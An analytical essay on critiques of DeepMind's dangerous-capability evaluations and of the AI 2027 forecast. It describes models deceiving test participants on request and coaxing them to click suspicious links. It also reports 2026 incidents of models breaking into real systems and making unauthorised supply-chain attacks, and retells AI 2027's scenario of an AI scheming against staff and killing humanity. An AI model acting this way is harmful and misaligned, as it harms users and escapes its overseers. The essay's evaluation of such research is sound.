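He also said that Phuong's team had grossly misread the paper from which they took the task, probably *Persuasion for Good* (2019). He said it was about helping people to encourage donations to good causes. But its subtitle describes work towards a "persuasive dialogue system", so testing whether a chatbot can persuade people to donate is hardly a misreading. In the older study, roughly four in ten of the people who agreed to donate during the conversation then gave nothing. Google's testers avoided the problem of unkept promises by asking for the amount afterwards.

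Phuong explained in her talk that one of the persuasion tests involves no hidden information, and the AI "is just directly trying" to get someone to act against their self-interest. Giving a bonus to charity is a harmless example of that. The critics have a better case on construct validity, or whether the test is good evidence about fraud, since a generous person can still be wary of a stranger's link.

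In a companion test that came closer to fraud, the model posed as a chatbot for learning new things while trying to get participants to click a suspicious link or run code they couldn't read. Pro got 43% of them to click the link, and Ultra got 14% to run the code. Google said the models succeeded partly because people in a paid study tend to trust what they find there.

Models have since become better at fundraising. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that language models outperformed people at writing donation appeals. Google's test used live conversation, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

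### Intentions

Bender's main objection, one she often makes, was that the paper attributes intentions to a text predictor. She enjoyed the prompts, which instruct an "agent" to be honest or to deceive, and suggested reading them as a story their writers were telling themselves about what the model was doing.

The episode's argument for the fan fiction label is strongest here, because the prompts give the model a role to play. Listwan describes a run in which the model told a participant "Let me check..." while its reasoning included "I will pretend to look it up". The testers had asked for deception, and the model's response, which looks like scheming, is what a deceiver in a story might write.

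The role-play doesn't invalidate the test of capability, because a fraudster could assign the same model the same role. But a model that deceives on request may never do so otherwise, so the test can't show whether it would deceive unprompted. Google's later report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) covers that question. An outside group tested, among other things, how prone the model was to deceive users or developers about what it had done. Google's own tests suggested that the risk of severe harm was low, because the models had little awareness of their situation.

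Bender also said that producing text from text "isn't actually dangerous" and merely confuses people into seeing a mind. She was thinking of chat, but people also run computers by typing text, so a model that can type commands can alter a server without confusing anybody.

Some of the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the researchers were telling themselves a frightening story. In a test called "web of lies", the models were much worse than people at talking participants out of the right answer to a simple factual question. Human persuaders shifted participants' beliefs by 23 percentage points in the wrong direction, Gemini 1.0 Pro by nine, and Ultra by one, which is indistinguishable from zero. Bender complained that participants had to state their beliefs as percentages, which she found "very less wrong", a reference to the rationalist website LessWrong. That requirement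 may well reflect the researchers' social circle, as does Alkhatib's discovery that Phuong had spoken at an effective altruism conference, but neither has any bearing on whether the models could lie well.

### Real contexts, citations and dots

Alkhatib was angriest at a sentence in which Phuong's team said they did not target "highly contextualized misuse scenarios", such as particular groups spreading disinformation on social media. Alkhatib, who trained in anthropology, compared this to a surgeon who dislikes bodily fluids. He and Bender would rather have discussed data centres' electricity use, which was keeping coal plants open during a summer of lethal heat.

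Narrowing a study is normal, and clicking a suspicious link can cause real harm. But he was right that a score on an isolated skill means little until someone connects it to what attackers do. Phuong conceded in her talk that the link between the tests and the threats was "very rough" and that none of the tests was yet hard enough to justify radical action. She was not answering the podcast, and neither she nor co-authors such as Rohin Shah and Toby Shevlane appear to have replied to it publicly.

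Bender's complaints about the citations have mixed merit. Phuong's team cited a 2020 paper by Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse for the concern that AI persuasion could aid recruitment to extremist ideologies. Bender knew that paper and objected that it was about people using the technology to fill message boards so that potential recruits would feel less alone. The sentence she read out is vague enough to include that use, but a reader would be unlikely to guess it. She also looked up a source cited for the claim that language models can become autonomous agents and found nothing relevant, but by her own account she only skimmed it.

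Bender had a stronger objection to the summary table, which rates each ability with up to four filled dots. She said it looked like "fake data". The paper gives numbers and charts further on, but someone had to decide how many dots each result should get. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise noted that DeepMind had no predetermined thresholds for its scores. The objection is probably a good one, since both supporters and critics of this kind of research make it.

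### arXiv and reproducibility

The paper states that nobody can faithfully reproduce its experiments on Google's public products, because the testers used versions without the usual safety training. Bender considered this enough reason to reject the word "rigorous" in the abstract, though the abstract offers a "rigorous science" only as a goal. She also found that an appendix directed readers to a web page for the prompts, and Google could change that page at any time.

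These were serious faults in March 2024, and Google has partly fixed them. It put its in-house hacking challenges online, so outsiders can try them on other models. It also ran many of the same tests on Gemma 2, a downloadable model closely related to Gemini, and published the scores. Nobody outside Google can rerun the original Gemini experiments, but sceptics can now test Gemma 2 themselves.

Alkhatib's argument about arXiv is harder to answer. Defenders of preprints say the format lets people without connections contribute to science. Alkhatib pointed out that Google's researchers have PhDs and know how to submit a paper to a conference, so they can't claim to be shut out. He suspected that they wanted the authority of a paper without the review. Bender added that computer scientists often cite the arXiv copies of papers that *have* passed review at prestigious conferences, which makes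 everything else on the site look approved too. The pun on Archive of Our Own also refers to this lack of review, since that site lets writers publish without an editor.

The work did gain authority, as Hinton's citation in *Science* showed. But review might not have caught everything, since even a critic with statistical training misjudged the error bars. Outside groups also examined Google's models. According to *Gemini* (2023), they designed their own tests of Gemini Ultra, including tests of its cyber capabilities, and wrote their reports independently. But Google chose the groups and briefed them on what to cover, which makes the process very different from anonymous review.

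### The case for testing early

People who run such tests don't need to believe that today's model is dangerous. Beth Barnes, co-founder of the testing organisation METR, said in AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024) that its mission is to "have the world not be taken by surprise by dangerous AI stuff happening". Phuong said that DeepMind's tests should give warning "some amount of time before" anyone could exploit a capability, so that the company can add safeguards. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, aims to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI".

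On this view, a low score is useful as a baseline for later models. Ultra solved 37% of a set of easier hacking puzzles, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, released within a few months, solved 82%. On the in-house challenges, the number solved rose only from three to four out of 13. Alkhatib's comparison of such tests to checking whether a chair has started eating its owner leaves out this kind of change.

Defenders of the tests also have doubts about them. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, argued that governments need reliable measurements of AI but that the way researchers test models "isn't mature enough" to supply them. It wanted harder tests that were more clearly tied to catastrophic risks. This is close to the critics' complaint about context, but Open Philanthropy wanted to improve the tests rather than ridicule them as the podcast did.

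### The cyber results and incidents of 2026

Cybersecurity has since changed the most. AISI now tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attacker must complete a long series of steps. In November 2025 it estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, two models then exceeded the faster trend. In December 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's two newest models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run.

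That network had no active defenders, and AISI has said that its ranges also lack the defensive tools of a well-protected company. The results therefore don't show that the models could break into every bank. But the results are hard to dismiss as criti-hype because they come from a government body with no model to sell.

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into outside organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed cases of their own. AISI published an incident report about an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during one of its routine tests. AISI also found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more prone than earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with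 software that other people rely on.

OpenAI's announcement of a "cyber incident" prompted the episode that Bender and Hanna recorded on 3 August 2026, "Rumors of a Singularity Have Been Grossly Exaggerated". By then Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was saying that the Singularity, the point at which AI progress runs beyond human control or prediction, had already begun. In their notes, the hosts put "cyber incident" in quotation marks and promise to tear up claims of "mathy maths combusting into consciousness" ("mathy maths" is their name for AI). They also write that OpenAI's "products" caused the incident, which is a sensible choice of word because it leaves the company responsible for what it built.

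But consciousness isn't relevant here, and people can laugh at Altman's Singularity and still take the break-ins seriously. The break-ins also caused harm in a real context, the kind of harm Bender and Alkhatib had accused DeepMind of avoiding.

In several of the incidents, the people testing for dangerous capabilities had helped to cause the harm, which gives critics a better objection than any in episode 36. Testers now have to contain the models they test, which hardly mattered when Gemini 1.0 Ultra could solve three puzzles out of 13. On 1 October 2026, AISI described the security changes it had made to its own evaluations and the work that remained.

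## The AI 2027 scenario

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a website launched on 3 April 2025, described AI models that did not exist yet. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He wrote *AI 2027* with the forecaster Eli Lifland, the AI safety researcher Thomas Larsen, the Harvard student Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander.

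"AI 2027" follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In 2025 companies sell unreliable assistants that can do tasks such as ordering a burrito. In 2026 OpenBrain uses its model Agent-1 to speed up its own research. Early in 2027 China steals the weights of Agent-2 (the numbers that make up the trained model), which narrows OpenBrain's lead. AIs take over the coding and then the rest of the research, and within about a year OpenBrain has superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. When staff find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, a joint company and government committee votes on whether to slow down.

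Readers then choose between two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes six to four to continue. The AI trains its successors to share its goals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer design and ends up with AI whose goals match its makers' goals, though they have only a few months to check this.

### AI that speeds up AI research

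In episode 56, Bender and Hanna correctly identified the story's central idea, that AI becomes good enough to do AI research, which produces better AI. AI 2027 measures this with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would have made in 1.5 weeks without it. The multiplier covers only better training methods, which AI 2027 estimates make up about half of AI progress, with the other half coming from more computing power. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, and Agent-2 raises it to 3 in January 2027.

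A high multiplier doesn't guarantee an explosion, as an example in AI 2027 shows. Suppose human researchers halve the cost of training a certain kind of model every year. With a multiplier of 100, AIs would halve it every 3.65 days. But if the humans would have hit hard limits after five to ten halvings, the AIs would hit the same limits after 18 to 37 days. The scenario therefore needs both a high multiplier and a great deal left to discover. AI 2027 estimates that the climb from research engineer to superintelligence takes a year, but says it could plausibly go five times faster or slower, which would be anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

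They also published separate forecasts of computing power, security, AI's goals, the date of automated coding and the speed of AI progress after that. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview about the project, Lifland explained that the team made the computing forecast early and used it in the story. The forecasts of dates and speed came later, so they were not the source of the year 2027. They influenced the spacing of some milestones, but changing the story's dates would have been a lot of work, so they were mainly "an explanation of our reasoning".

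### Why the authors wrote a story

AI 2027 describes claims about the future as "often frustratingly vague". It was meant to be concrete enough for others to say where it was wrong, and it offered prizes for rival scenarios. Lifland told AXRP that people often said AI might take over without working out what that would look like. He also said that a scenario reaches a wide audience because it "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument.

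Readers have reason to be wary of that last advantage, because every added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true but may make it easier to believe. Lifland acknowledged that detail lowers the probability, and recalled giving the specific goals of the story's AI a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

He also described the opposite mistake. Suppose each month has a 3% chance of some very strange event. A forecaster who writes down the most likely outcome for every month will never include one. But the chance of at least one over 30 months is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%, so the forecast looks sensible but is too uneventful. This is a fair reason to include some dramatic events in a scenario, but not to believe that any particular one will happen.

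The AI 2027 website says that Alexander "volunteered to rewrite our content in an engaging style", and that the fun parts are his and the boring parts are the other authors'. Bender read this passage out on the show. According to Lifland, Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the last, and probably contributed a great deal to the scenario's success.

### The objections in episode 56

Apart from the "bad fan fiction" remark, most of what Bender and Hanna said in the episode did not depend on the fan fiction label.

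Some of the criticism concerned AI itself. AI 2027 says that a model trained to predict text develops internal circuitry that encodes vast knowledge, and Bender replied, "None of that's true." She also denied that such models were a few steps from doing real programming, arguing that a computer science degree covers testing and algorithm design as well as the syntax of a language. If she is right, the events in the scenario would never begin. This is the most important of the objections, and it has held up worst, given what models did in mathematics and hacking in 2026.

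AI 2027 uses the word "taste" for judging what to study and which experiments to run. In the scenario, Agent-2 has the research taste of an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile. Hanna disliked the word and thought this showed a fundamental misunderstanding of how research happens. Some researchers do choose better experiments than others, and in principle one can measure that, although the percentile sounds falsely exact.

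The hosts also attacked the evidence. Hanna said that the rationalists' "numbers are completely made up". When she reached OpenBrain's giant data centres, she asked where the estimate came from, since Microsoft and others were already cutting back construction. Bender pointed to AI 2027's statement that its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 came largely from "extrapolating straight lines" on computing power, algorithms and test scores. That is a reasonable method for a year or two, and it means the numbers weren't all invented. But AI 2027 warns in the same passage that its forecast is much less grounded after 2026, when its intelligence explosion happens.

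Bender and Hanna's criticisms of how the scenario portrays society were stronger. AI 2027 describes a 10,000-person protest against AI in Washington in late 2026. Hanna, who has studied protest, said that this isn't a big protest for the city and that people march about jobs and the economy, not about a technology in the abstract. A viewer, Abstract Tesseract, searched the text for the word "union" and found it "zero times". Bender noticed that the president is a "he" who calmly defers to his advisers. Since AI 2027 was published in April 2025, this had to mean Donald Trump, and she said that "none of this sounds like Trump chaos."

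These complaints matter to the forecast because a committee's vote decides between the two endings, so a thin picture of politics makes both less credible. Later events also give Hanna some support. The hosts write in the notes to Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026) that voters in the November 2026 elections widely rejected building data centres. Opposition to something being built near people's homes is much closer to the kind Hanna described.

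Finally, both hosts objected to the scenario's politics. Hanna compared the chapter "China Wakes Up" to American anti-immigration propaganda from the turn of the twentieth century. Bender pointed to footnotes explaining that China's spies might be acting under coercion, and took them as a sign that the authors "know they're being gross". Predicting that a government will steal valuable technology isn't prejudice in itself. But the slowdown ending, which the hosts mostly skipped, supports their objection better, because the American AI turns out well and the Chinese one is still treacherous.

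Hanna thought AI 2027 was written for people such as Elon Musk and others close to Trump. "People believe it and they want to influence policy," she said, "and that's upsetting."

### Is it passed off as non-fiction?

Emily Bender's later charge of disguise is accurate only if "AI 2027" concealed that it was fiction. "AI 2027" calls itself a scenario, describes OpenBrain as fictional and admits to an "impossible task". A column in The Star from launch week described it as "a detailed fictional scenario".

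On the other hand, AI 2027 opens with "We predict", calls its scenario a "best guess" and states that its "goal is predictive accuracy". A panel beside the story gives dated figures, including the share of American electricity that AI uses. Novelists do not promise accuracy, so the work is best described as a forecast in the form of fiction.

The authors chose a title that was easy to misread, and it was mistaken for the date by which they thought superintelligence more likely than not. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year, while their medians (the dates they thought as likely to be too early as too late) were somewhat later. Lifland told AXRP that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but that his median had moved later by publication.

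Bender was right that the authors sought influence. They wrote that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation", but they hoped to start a debate about how to steer AI. The AI Futures Project has since published proposals for regulation and another scenario, "AI 2040: Plan A", which it calls the "least bad plan" it knows of. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. But think tanks openly seek influence, and doing so is not evidence of disguise.

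AI 2027 compares itself to the American military's war games about Taiwan. Its authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis. These exercises can show that a plan depends on something nobody has arranged, or that two sides have reason to escalate, but not how likely the starting situation is, because the organisers choose it. For example, if the players start with an AI that can automate research, their moves aren't evidence that such an AI will exist.

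Conventional scenario planners guard against this by writing several futures. CFG, a European think tank that published its own AI scenarios, started from 25 factors that could shape AI's development. It compared this method to those of climate scientists and the oil company Shell, who list underlying drivers to build "diverse, robust futures". AI 2027 has two endings, but they share everything up to the autumn of 2027, so there is no version for readers who doubt the intelligence explosion. Lifland said that the team also tried to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving the problem in two or three months, but couldn't make one realistic. The team learned something useful about its own assumptions from the attempt.

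### The authors' replies

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) do not appear to have answered Bender or Hanna by name, but they did expect the general charge. In the PDF edition of *AI 2027*, they wrote that dismissing talk of superintelligence as hype would be "a grave mistake" and that they had "no desire to hype AI ourselves". In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures Blogging And AMA*, Alexander pointed readers to a post linking some of the best objections to the team's responses.

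Their main defence is Kokotajlo's record. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a scenario in which they say he predicted export controls on AI chips, training runs costing $100 million and models that reason step by step. They concede he also got many things wrong. One good forecast by one person doesn't prove much, but it is the right kind of answer to critics who say the numbers are invented. Lifland said that including more wild events might have been more realistic but would have given critics more "ammo".

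### How the predictions have fared

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's first nine months with actual events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. They were grading their own predictions, but they published the individual results, including several unflattering ones.

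| Prediction | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

In episode 56, Bender read aloud AI 2027's forecast that models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. She didn't offer a forecast of her own. The best score was 72% at the start of the forecast period, and models made about a fifth of the predicted gain by the deadline. At the end of 2025 the best score was 81%, still below the forecast.

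The authors also admitted an error in a graph they had shared, which showed the length of coding tasks, measured in human working time, that models could complete 80% of the time. Actual progress was 0.66 times the pace shown on the faulty graph and 1.04 times the pace in a central run of their model. A skeptic could fairly cite the mistake, although the corrected forecast was very accurate.

Hanna's remark about data centres held up poorly. Lifland and Kokotajlo found growth in computing power mostly on pace, so the industry did not shrink, whatever Microsoft was cutting in April 2025. Her doubt about the size of OpenBrain's models has held up better. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no company had done a substantially larger training run than GPT-4.5's, though that model had been released a year before.

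An outside assessment, *AI 2027 vs. Reality*, concluded that alignment problems, in which AI pursues aims its makers didn't intend, were appearing well before the capabilities expected to cause them. In the AI 2027 scenario, ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 by late 2025. That looks too optimistic after the break-ins of 2026.

At 65% of the predicted pace, the 21 months from publication to January 2027 become about 32, which moves the start of the explosion to late 2027 and its end to mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow as well, so their adjusted estimate was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

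They then moved their dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They also conceded "huge weaknesses" in their earlier method, which relied on task lengths, because nobody knew what length would amount to full automation, or whether any finite length would.

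### The update of November 2026

The biggest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, and called for a pause.

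Their main evidence was a study of Anthropic by METR, the testing organisation. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of tests had risen by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times the earlier rate of about 15. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed.

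Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to the old pace of 1 gives about 1.7, the figure that Lifland and colleagues use for the speed-up due to AI. They calculate that this is five months ahead of AI 2027. The 1.7 covers all AI progress, so it isn't comparable with Agent-2's multiplier of 3, which covers only training methods. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by then. The forecasters had overestimated the pace of progress in 2025 and then underestimated it in 2026.

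Bender and Hanna's old questions about evidence are worth asking here. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. By the same calculation as before, an estimate of 1.1 would mean that AI caused a speed-up of only 8%. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) also reports that the public version omits the evidence for ruling out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and that METR called its 80% figure very uncertain. Construct validity matters again because progress on tests may speed up more than progress in the ability to do research. Several of the new forecasts, including one for research taste, extend recent trends in straight lines or exponential curves.

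Still, METR measured something inside a real company, which nobody could have done for the fictional OpenBrain. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger close to the rationalist community and so only partly an outsider, thought the authors had moved in the right direction but too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He added that it was a clear mistake to give superintelligence no meaningful chance of arriving that year.

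### Episode 56 revisited

By then, the scenario's central idea, that AI would automate AI research, had spread well beyond the AI Futures Project. In August, Booth's *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to achieve this. Anthropic published its own post on the subject, "When AI Builds Itself".

Bender and Hanna discussed that post in an episode they recorded on 16 November 2026, six days after the authors' update, and referred back to episode 56. In its episode notes, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 pairs the post with an article about leading Democrats' plans for AI safety ahead of the 2028 election, and accuses the party of growing closer to the technology industry and to "'AI safety' grifters". The hosts were therefore still worried, as in April 2025, about how close these ideas are to the mainstream. Their reference list includes neither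 METR's study nor the new forecast.
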